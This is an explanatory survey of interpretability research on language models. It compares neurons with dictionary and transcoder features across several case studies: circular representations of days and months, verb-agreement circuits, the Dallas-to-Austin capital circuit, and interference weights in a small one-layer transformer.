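Whether the study contradicts the strong hypothesis depends on what we treat as the variable. If it is the character count, the hypothesis fails here, because the boundary heads need at least two dimensions to rotate it. If the variables are statements such as "between 35 and 55 characters", the hypothesis holds, since ten directions reproduce the curve with little error. These would be odd variables, though, because they can't all vary separately. At most six of ten directions in a six-dimensional space can be independent,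 and a boundary head moves all ten together. We could also defend the hypothesis by allowing one direction per count, but if we can always add directions, the hypothesis predicts very little.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends a version that makes predictions. It argues that if activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, larger dictionaries should keep the most common features and add rarer ones. In tests on two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had counterparts in all five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072. The evidence for a stable set of features is therefore stronger than the comparisons by Leask and colleagues had suggested. But the proof that the set is unique assumes that every combination of features can occur, up to the maximum number active at once.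 The count features don't meet this assumption, because a line can't have 10 and 100 characters at the same time.

### Circles for the days of the week

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, had already proposed a definition for features that need several dimensions. For them, a feature is a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input in some set. It is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, the numbers split into two groups a and b whose distribution has one of these forms:

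- separable: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so the groups are statistically independent;
- a mixture: p(a, b) = w p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)p(a, b), where the two parts don't overlap and δ(b) means that b is zero throughout the first.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. The latitude and longitude of places might be separable, and dog breeds with one direction each would be a mixture. Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible. Knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, so the coordinates aren't independent, and no straight line contains more than two of the points. Real activations rarely fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how reducible features are.

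Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary entries with similar directions and found circles for the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In early layers, they moved the starting day to another point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. This changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They concluded that the circle is the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 correctly.

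Later work has questioned this conclusion. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The model combined the inputs in layer 18, but the circle for the answer didn't appear at that position until layers 22 to 25. The addition also used circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. The earlier interventions are compatible with this, because they show that the circle carries the starting day or month, which the model needs however it does the addition.

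Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, asked whether positions between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours, as if the circle represented continuous time. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, but Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3°, and that phrases like "very rainy" had similar effects. Moving a day halfway towards the next changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change off the circle shifted it by one to two hours. When they moved the activation around the circle in an early layer, the output changed in seven steps. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

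This result may not apply to character counts, because there are only seven days of the week, while the counts in ordinary text fall all along Haiku's curve.

### Whether later layers use the curve

A model can also represent values along a curve without using the curvature. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B which of two numbers was larger. The model's representations of the numbers lay on a curve, but shifting each number's representation along a single direction was enough to change the answer. An attention head copied the first number's representation to the position of the second, the model added the two representations, and neurons compared the numbers in the resulting plane.

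For line breaks, the evidence from other models mostly favours the curve. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found the same geometric arrangement in Llama 3.1 70B, which uses it for tasks such as writing a sentence of exactly twelve words. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a helix for the character count in Llama 3.1 8B, whose line breaks missed the limit by 13.5 characters on average. Removing the helix made the breaks much worse. They then trained the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it on where lines should end, and the error fell to 7.3. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6. But copying only the improved helix into the original model barely lowered the error, from 13.5 to 12.9, so the training must also have changed something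 outside the helix that the model needs.

The activations alone don't show what later layers do with them, as with the coloured shapes in networks P and Q. The case for treating Haiku's curve as a unit is that the weights of its boundary heads shift the whole range of counts relative to the range of widths. Qwen's neurons compare numbers using one direction for each number, and Llama turns the month into an ordinary number before adding.

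## Circuits for verb agreement traced through neurons and through features

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, so "The parents" is followed by "are" and "The parent" by "is". To choose the right form, a language model has to detect whether the subject is plural, carry that information to the position just before the verb, and make the matching form more likely. Researchers have traced circuits for this behaviour using either neurons or dictionary features as nodes, sometimes in the same model, so we can compare the two units on one task.

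Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, adapted an existing dataset into a benchmark with four sentence structures:

| Structure | Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

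Each sentence has a partner in which the verb's subject is singular instead of plural, or the reverse, such as "The parent" for "The parents". In the last two structures, another noun stands between the subject and the verb, so a model can't rely on the nearest noun.

### How to find a circuit and test it

The method needs one number for how well the model does, and for agreement this is the logit difference:

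m = logit of the correct verb form − logit of the other form

A node is one unit at one position in the text, for example a particular neuron at the word "parents". The first step is to score every node by its effect on m. The direct way is to run the model on "The parents", replace the node's activation with its value from "The parent", and measure the change in m. Doing this for each node in turn would take too long, so researchers usually estimate all the effects at once from the slope of m with respect to each activation v:

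score = (v on the original − v on the partner) × slope of m

The estimate can be poor if the slope changes between the two values. Suppose m depends on v through ReLU(v − 2), and v is 3 on the original and 0 on the partner. The slope at 3 is 1, so the estimated effect is 3, but m changes by only 1. A method called integrated gradients averages the slope over several values between 0 and 3. The slope is 1 over a third of that range and 0 over the rest, so the average is ⅓ and the estimated effect is 3 × ⅓ = 1, which is correct. Marks and colleagues used ten such values.

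The second step is to average the scores over a training set and keep the k highest-scoring nodes. The third is to ablate all the others by setting each to its average activation over the dataset, then run the model on new sentences. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, M∖C everything except the circuit, and ∅ the model with every node ablated. Then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

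completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m(C) is the average logit difference with only the circuit left intact, and so on. The ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.6 for the circuit alone and 0.4 without the circuit, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1. Both tests are necessary because a model may have two copies of the same mechanism. A circuit that contained one copy could then have a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness would also be 1, because the other copy would still choose the right verb.

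Faithfulness in this sense concerns only the output, so a circuit can have a perfect score and still arrive at the verb by different steps than the whole model does.

### Neurons before and after the output projection

Marks and colleagues traced verb agreement in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, and on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Ablating a few features eliminated the behaviour, but hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

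This seemed like strong evidence for features as nodes, but it depended on what counted as a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the word loosely, for any coordinate of an activation vector. A simple MLP layer computes

h = f(W_in x)

output = W_out h

Their neurons were coordinates of the output, which the output projection W_out produces by mixing the entries of h. The entries of h are neurons in the stricter sense, since f acts on each one separately.

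This difference affects the size of a circuit. Suppose one entry of h detects plural subjects, and W_out writes it to four output coordinates with weights 1, −1, 1 and −1. If later layers use all four equally, a circuit needs one node for this detector before the projection but four nodes after it, each with a quarter of the effect. In a real layer, the detector's contribution can spread over thousands of coordinates.

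Arora, Wu and colleagues repeated the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), reading neurons either before or after the output projection. For each structure, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. Reading neurons before the projection gave circuits about 100 times smaller than reading them after it. This closed most of the gap in size with circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, though the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger.

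They closed the rest of the gap by improving the scores with relevance patching, a method that *RelP* (2025) had applied to agreement in the small Pythia model. For each input, it treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers. For example, the function SiLU multiplies a number z by a factor σ(z) between 0 and 1. At z = 1 the factor is 0.73, so the output is 0.73. The slope there is 0.93, so multiplying the input by the slope would overstate its contribution. Relevance patching holds the factor at 0.73, which gives the correct contribution. It also freezes the attention weights, and needs one backward pass through the model instead of ten. They used the frozen version only to score the nodes, and tested faithfulness and completeness on the original model.

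With these scores, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, much like circuits made of features. Neurons also did well when Arora and colleagues left out the partner sentences and compared each activation with zero instead. This is useful because ordinary text doesn't come in matched pairs.

So the earlier result shows little about neurons in the strict sense. But a short list of nodes can still be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". One neuron was active on plural nouns in several languages, which makes sense for this task. Another took negative values on plural subjects such as "they", but the automatic description of its negative values mentioned only direct references to objects or concepts. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still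 has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Marks and colleagues recruited human raters, who found features significantly more interpretable than neurons, although these were again neurons in the loose sense.

The edges between neurons add to the difficulty. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues scored up to 500,000 possible edges per example and removed the weakest. The circuit needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

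Neurons and features may also differ less than they seem to. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many of the features were close copies of single neurons, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both the direction they read and the direction they write. These copies made up a substantial fraction of the active features in late layers, and they were the only features that corresponded stably to something in the MLP layer. The other features varied more between training runs and had moved less from their random starting values. This suggests that, at least in late layers, a transcoder's most reliable features are the ones that copy neurons.

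### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, looked for the smallest circuit they could find in Pythia's one-billion-parameter model. They started with neurons that scored highly under relevance patching, added a few by hand, and removed those that made little difference. This left 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and are highly active when it is plural. The head carries the information to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb. Some of these eight seem to oppose the correct form.

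Yao and colleagues measured necessity and sufficiency instead of completeness and faithfulness. For sentences like "The key to the cabinet", the model's average preference for the correct verb was 3.48, measured as a difference in log probability. Ablating the circuit reduced it to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity was (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48 = 78%. To measure sufficiency, they left the rest of the model running on the original sentence and gave the circuit the activations it has for "The keys to the cabinet". The preference fell to −2.29. Changing the sentence itself would have taken it to −3.48, so the sufficiency was

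(3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

They chose this test because it is hard to identify the rest of a circuit, especially for a single component. But it is easier to pass than a faithfulness test, because everything outside the circuit keeps working. The 18 neurons and the head could not choose verbs by themselves. For example, the first MLP layer is outside the circuit, but ablating it at the subject disrupts the whole model. Yao and colleagues present the circuit as one route for number information and note that a second head also carries some.

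Even this circuit includes more than neurons. A single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output accounted for essentially all of the head's effect on agreement. Yao and colleagues had to train a search procedure on examples to find this direction, because it doesn't correspond to any one coordinate.

### From Dallas to Austin

Features might be more useful for behaviours with several steps than for agreement, which is simple. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used features to trace how a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for saying "Austin", which suggests that the model identifies the state before it produces the answer.

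Arora and colleagues repeated this study with neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 50 similar questions. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold. They picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

- capital
- state
- Dallas
- Texas
- say a capital
- say Austin

They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' labels. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still named state capitals, but of other states. Changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions.

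This is good evidence that the intermediate steps are visible in neurons, but weaker evidence that someone could have discovered them by studying neurons, because the six groups match categories that Lindsey and colleagues had already reported, and the 23 neurons were hand-picked from the 257.

### Cross-layer transcoders and their error nodes

Lindsey and colleagues took their features from a cross-layer transcoder, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. With ordinary transcoders, one for each MLP layer, a signal that several layers amplify appears as a chain of similar features. On a prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features with ordinary transcoders, which the cross-layer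 transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. On a single prompt about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the output was 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

Shorter chains are easier to follow, but they may leave out steps the model takes. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. If the model does work this way, the shorter graph is less accurate.

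Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the transcoder could replace all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model at once. With 10 million features, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original for about 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest predictions by using only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. To study a particular prompt, they corrected for the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's imitation, and copied the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model. The corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

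In the resulting graph, each correction is an error node. It affects later nodes, but nothing leads into it, so researchers can't trace a path back past it. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the words of the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes. The problem can be much worse on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

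Marks and colleagues had similar trouble with verb agreement. They included the sparse autoencoders' errors as nodes, although these made up only 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Leaving out the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, more than leaving out those in the attention and MLP layers. They point out that an error node can't be fairly compared with a neuron, because it contains a vector of unexplained activity. A count of "under 100 nodes" can therefore include a few that are much larger than the others. Neurons need no error nodes because together they reproduce the layer's output exactly.

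Ameisen and colleagues compared their features with neurons, setting all neuron activations below a threshold to zero to make the neurons sparse and more interpretable. Transcoder features, especially cross-layer ones, were substantially better on every measure, including automated tests of interpretability. Arora and colleagues object that this isn't the most informative comparison, because it doesn't show what happens when all the neurons are used as nodes and the rest of the tracing method stays the same. Ameisen and colleagues say that neurons could replace the transcoder in their method and still yield useful insights. So far, the main argument for features is that they are easier to interpret, while the main argument for neurons is that they need no extra training and leave no errors.

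### Circuits for one prompt or one task

Researchers usually choose a circuit's nodes for one prompt or one task, whichever units they use. Arora and colleagues built the Dallas circuit from a single question and the agreement circuits from a few hundred sentences of fixed form. Such a circuit may not apply to other sentences that seem to require the same ability.

A circuit found on one kind of sentence sometimes works on others. Yao and colleagues found their circuit using sentences with a prepositional phrase, then tested it on 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia. Its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%, close to the results on the original sentences. It also worked for sentences with relative clauses, but failed when they added an adverb before the verb. In the smaller Pythia model, Marks and colleagues found that the circuits for agreement across relative clauses and across prepositional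 phrases overlapped considerably, but had less in common with the circuits for the other two structures they studied.

Features that sound general can also be specific to certain prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature was active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders tended to have more specialised features. To deal with this, Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand, and the right grouping can differ from one prompt to the next. They also studied prompt-independent connections between features, but many of the strongest were hard to interpret.

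A graph of one prompt can also omit nodes whose inactivity affects the output. In network A, which computes XOR, h₂ is zero for the input (1, 0), so a graph of active nodes would omit it, although the output is 1 only because h₂ is zero. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for well-known names suppress features for being unable to answer. They found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin.

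The circuit for a task can change during training while the behaviour stays much the same. Yao and colleagues examined their model at many points in training. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, it already chose the right verb for both sentences in 99% of pairs, but two heads other than the one in the final circuit carried most of the information about grammatical number. By step 18,000, the head in the final circuit had become the most important. A circuit found at step 2,000 would therefore have described the finished model poorly, even though the model did about as well on grammar at both stages.

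### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

Ameisen and colleagues build attribution graphs, in which each edge records how much one node contributed to another on a particular prompt. A computational graph also specifies how to calculate each node's value from its inputs, so it can be used to calculate the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* emphasises this distinction and acknowledges that its own graphs are attribution graphs.

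XOR shows the difference. Network A computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

For the input (1, 1), each input contributes 1 to h₁ and 1 to h₂, the bias contributes −1 to h₂, and h₁ and h₂ contribute 2 and −2 to the output. These numbers make up the attribution graph. They account for the output of 0, but they don't determine the output for (0, 0). If we assume every contribution shrinks in proportion to its source, h₁ becomes 0, h₂ becomes −1, and the output becomes 2. The real output is 0 because the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The three equations are a computational graph and give the right answer for every input.

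Even the recorded contributions can be misleading when they are estimated from slopes. For example, if an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one word, a small change elsewhere barely affects where it attends, so the slope tends to underestimate the effect of removing a node completely.

Frozen attention creates a larger gap in the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. Their graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because it followed the first "Aunt". For verb agreement, the gap affects the step that requires grammar, which is choosing the noun that sets the verb's number. In "The secretaries near the cars", that noun is "secretaries", not "cars". A graph with frozen attention can show that a head carried the plural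 from the subject to the verb, but not why the head attended to that noun.

The transcoder itself can calculate outputs, because its features have equations like those of network A. Without the corrections, it can do this for any prompt, but its outputs matched the 18-layer model's only about half the time in the test. With the corrections, they match exactly, but someone has to run the original model on each new prompt to get the corrections. Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits can also produce a verb for a new sentence, by running Llama with all the other neurons held at their averages. This calculation still relies on Llama's weights and attention layers, and no one has yet described in simpler terms what the 200 neurons compute.

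## Reading the connections between features in a one-layer transformer

The circuits for verb agreement and for Dallas apply to the prompts researchers used to find them. But part of every connection in such a circuit depends only on the weights, so it is the same on all prompts. If researchers could read that part directly, they could describe how two features interact in general, without drawing a new attribution graph for each prompt.

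Connections between features are easier to read in a transformer because the residual stream carries a feature's activation to a later feature, multiplied by a fixed number. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this number a virtual weight. The network doesn't store it, but researchers can calculate it from the weights that connect each feature to the residual stream.

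### One input and all inputs

For transcoder features, the virtual weight is the fixed factor described earlier, the product of the direction d that feature s writes and the direction e that feature t reads:

w = e · d

The influence of s on t for a particular input x is then

influence(x) = (activation of s on x) × w

For example, if d = (2, 1) and e = (1, −1), then w = 2 − 1 = 1. If s has an activation of 3, it adds 3 to the input of t.

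When an attention head carries the signal from one position in the text to another, the head's matrix M transforms d, so w = e · Md. The influence is also multiplied by how much the head attends to the earlier position, which, like the activation, depends on the input. If M swaps the two coordinates, Md is (1, 2) and w is −1. With an attention of 0.5, the same activation of 3 adds 3 × 0.5 × (−1) = −1.5.

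Ameisen and colleagues used this formula for the edges of their attribution graphs. Their cross-layer features write to several layers, so d is the sum of everything s writes before the layer where t reads. Only the activations and attention patterns change from one prompt to the next.

Some researchers have therefore tried to explain models from these weights alone. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) does this for image models, arguing that the alternative, averaging the influence of features over a large dataset, takes a lot of computation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) multiplies the direction a feature reads by the vector for each input token to find the tokens that switch the feature on. It then multiplies the direction the feature writes by the output weights for each token to find the tokens the feature makes more likely. Dunefsky and colleagues had found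 the Polish surnames in a similar way.

### Interference weights

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how virtual weights can mislead. Suppose a network has features for recipes, chess notation and legal contracts, and each feature writes and reads along one of three unit vectors that are 120° apart:

- recipes: (1, 0)
- chess notation: (−0.5, 0.87)
- contracts: (−0.5, −0.87)

The virtual weight from each feature to its counterpart in the next layer is 1, and the weight between any two different features is cos 120° = −0.5. The −0.5 results only from superposition, which fits three directions into a plane, and it would be the same if no text had ever contained both a recipe and chess notation. Someone reading the weights might mistake it for evidence that the network suppresses chess notation when it processes a recipe.

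The effect of this weight depends on the text. If only the recipe feature is active, the chess feature in the next layer receives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0, so the weight makes no difference. If both are active at strength 1, each counterpart receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half of what it should. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) takes this into account by defining the interference between features i and j as

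Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × (average of zᵢzⱼ)

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the strengths of the two features. For features that never occur together, the average is zero, and so is the interference.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, compared two definitions of an interference weight. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, which is the value it would have if the network had enough dimensions to keep all the features apart. In the example, the ideal value between different features is 0, so the whole −0.5 is interference. Under the second definition, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss.

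They also trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. When they trained two of these networks from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The useful weights were also larger, so a reader could have ignored the small ones. But in a more realistic version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and more complicated connections between them, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size.

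Features can sometimes share weights without harm. If two features lie at opposite ends of one axis and the network needs to double both, a single weight of 2 is enough. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) had already noted that interference between weights can sometimes help, whereas interference between features always seemed harmful.

In larger models, the evidence for interference weights was indirect. Ameisen and colleagues checked which connected pairs among 1,000 features of their 18-layer model were ever active together in 150 million tokens. Many pairs never were, including a significant proportion of those with extremely large positive weights. These weights may still be useful, because the pairs might be active together in text outside the sample. The largest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game also connected it to many features with no clear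 relation to games.

Ameisen and colleagues tried two remedies. One was multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly its two features are active together. This moved many unrelated features down the game feature's list and kept relevant ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee. But some tiny virtual weights now ranked highly because their features were often active together. The method also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that always switches another off is never active at the same time.

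The other remedy was to study a narrow set of inputs. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues used the 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For instance, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, or in 7 and 8, contributed to features for saying a number that ends in 5.

### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

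Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, set out to find specific interference weights in a trained transformer and measure the harm they do. (They attribute the earlier finding about unused weights to Claude 3.5 Haiku, though the analysis they cite names the 18-layer model.)

Their one-layer model has 2.9 million parameters, with four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, using a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. To make every virtual weight an exact product of matrices, they left out the normalisation steps that in most transformers rescale the residual stream differently for each input.

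They also trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to imitate the MLP layer. They could then rewrite the whole model as connections between tokens, positions in the text, features and logits. There are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 possible inputs, and each attention head needs its own set of connections:

| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input → logit | 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 21 million |
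| Input → feature | 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 21 million |
| Feature → logit | 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 17 million |
| Input → attention head → logit | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 84 million |
| Input → attention head → feature | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 84 million |
| Input ↔ input, which determines attention | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 ≈ 105 million |

The total is about 331 million, or 115 times the number of parameters. The rewritten model gives exactly the same outputs as the original if it includes a correction for the transcoder's errors. Turner and colleagues did not assign this correction to any virtual weight.

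### ACETYLCHOLINE

The training text includes academic paper titles in capital letters, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter. The last step is to predict "E" after the token "IN". Three paths contribute to the logit of every token in the vocabulary: one directly from the current token and its position, one through attention, and one through the MLP layer.

"E" is the only continuation that scores fairly well on all three paths, though none of them ranks it first. The direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION", which would make the nonexistent word ACETYLCHOLINATION.

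The direct path combines the contributions of the token and its position. For the token "IN" alone, the largest virtual weight leads to "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the model's training data. A reader of the weights would expect the pair to be fairly common, because Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had explained that the direct path can only represent which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

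The model's limited number of dimensions can explain how such a weight arises. The model has 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million direct connections from tokens to logits, but the two matrices that determine them, one for the tokens and one for the logits, contain only 2.1 million numbers. Training can't adjust each connection separately, because changing the vector for "IN" changes its connections to many tokens. If training could have set the weight from "IN" to "utions" separately, there would have been no reason to make it large.

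This example also avoids the common objection that the features might be wrong. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so its strength doesn't depend on how well the transcoder divided up the MLP layer.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. A weight's *effectiveness* is the size of its expected effect on the model's output probabilities. Its *helpfulness* is the average increase in loss from removing it, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness.

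The formula for effectiveness is

effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists how much the weight adds to each logit, p is the model's probability for each token, Var_p is the variance of a's entries, weighted by p, and E is the average over a sample of text. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The result approximates the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the weight. KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The approximation comes from the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive a distribution is to small changes.

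If a weight leads directly to the logit of a single token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness(w) = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activation of the source, or simply 1 when the source is a token and that token is present. The factor pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is close to zero if the model already considers token j almost impossible or almost certain. In those cases, even a large weight barely changes the prediction.

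The helpfulness of the same weight is

helpfulness(w) = E[ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × (1 if j is the correct token, otherwise 0)]

When j is wrong, only the logarithm remains, and it is negative for any positive weight. Removing the weight therefore always lowers the loss, if only slightly. Since "utions" is never correct after "IN" in the training data, any positive weight between them raises the loss there.

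An example with invented numbers shows how the scores can reverse the order of two weights. Suppose a token has a weight of 2 to continuation A, which the model gives a probability of 0.0001 and which never occurs. It has a weight of only 1 to continuation B, which has a probability of 0.2 and follows 20% of the time. For each occurrence of the token, the scores are:

| Continuation | Virtual weight | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
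|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.0002 | −0.00009 |
| B | 1 | 0.08 | 0.065 |

The smaller weight is 400 times as effective, and it is helpful while the larger one is harmful. In the real model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted these weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the rest of the top few were also plausible endings in capital letters.

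Effectiveness takes much less computation than helpfulness. One pass through about 537 million tokens was enough to measure it for all 331 million weights. Helpfulness also takes little computation for weights that lead directly to logits, but a lot for the others. It also takes a lot of text to tell whether a weight is helpful on average, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Turner and colleagues therefore measured helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples, using up to a billion tokens.

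For each weight leading into a feature, they calculated what the feature's activation would be without that weight and how this would change the logits. This method accounts for inhibition, because removing a strong negative weight can switch a feature on.

### Four lists of weights

Sorting by effectiveness matters more for some units than for others. For "IN", the size of a virtual weight was only weakly related to its helpfulness. But one feature for Chinese text could be understood from its virtual weights alone. Its largest weights led to Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its most negative weights led to tokens such as "European". These weights were also helpful, and sorting them by effectiveness changed little.

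A feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, gave a less clear result. Its largest virtual weights led to Arabic script and were ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moved them down the list, but some of the most harmful weights stayed near the top, among the helpful ones.

The most complicated of these cases was a feature that is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in the repeated declarations of computer code. Position in the text affects this feature both directly and through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99. The feature's largest positive weights came from positions, so it had seemed to depend on how far into the text a line break was.

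The weights with the most effect were negative ones from spaces and other whitespace. In code, both line breaks and spaces attend to earlier tokens such as "public", which push the feature towards activating. The negative weights prevent the feature from activating on spaces, so it responds mainly to line breaks. Turner and colleagues needed activations to work this out. By running the model on 271 stretches of text, they found that the position effects cancelled. Looking only at the largest virtual weights would have led them to the wrong explanation.

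### How many weights the model needs

Turner and colleagues then asked whether removing ineffective weights would leave a model small enough to read. They measured the increase in loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The model's loss on new text was 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among all tokens.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats, which is only 1.4% of the model's advantage over guessing. Removing the smallest virtual weights instead raised the loss much more at every level of pruning.

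However, the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the weights, roughly the original number of parameters, the model became much worse.

A better score might allow more pruning, so they estimated how many weights are helpful. Of 7,765 randomly sampled weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect at all. Some of the positive averages were too small to distinguish from zero, but even without them, tens of percent of the weights were helpful. In all six groups of connections, the most effective weights were helpful, and the top one was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate effectiveness.

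Most of the benefit comes from a small share of the weights. The top 2.4% of the sampled weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness of all the helpful weights in the sample, and the top 13.6% account for 99%. In the full model, these shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights. Eight million is still nearly three times the original parameter count, but Turner and colleagues consider using these weights an intriguing option if they turn out to be easy to interpret.

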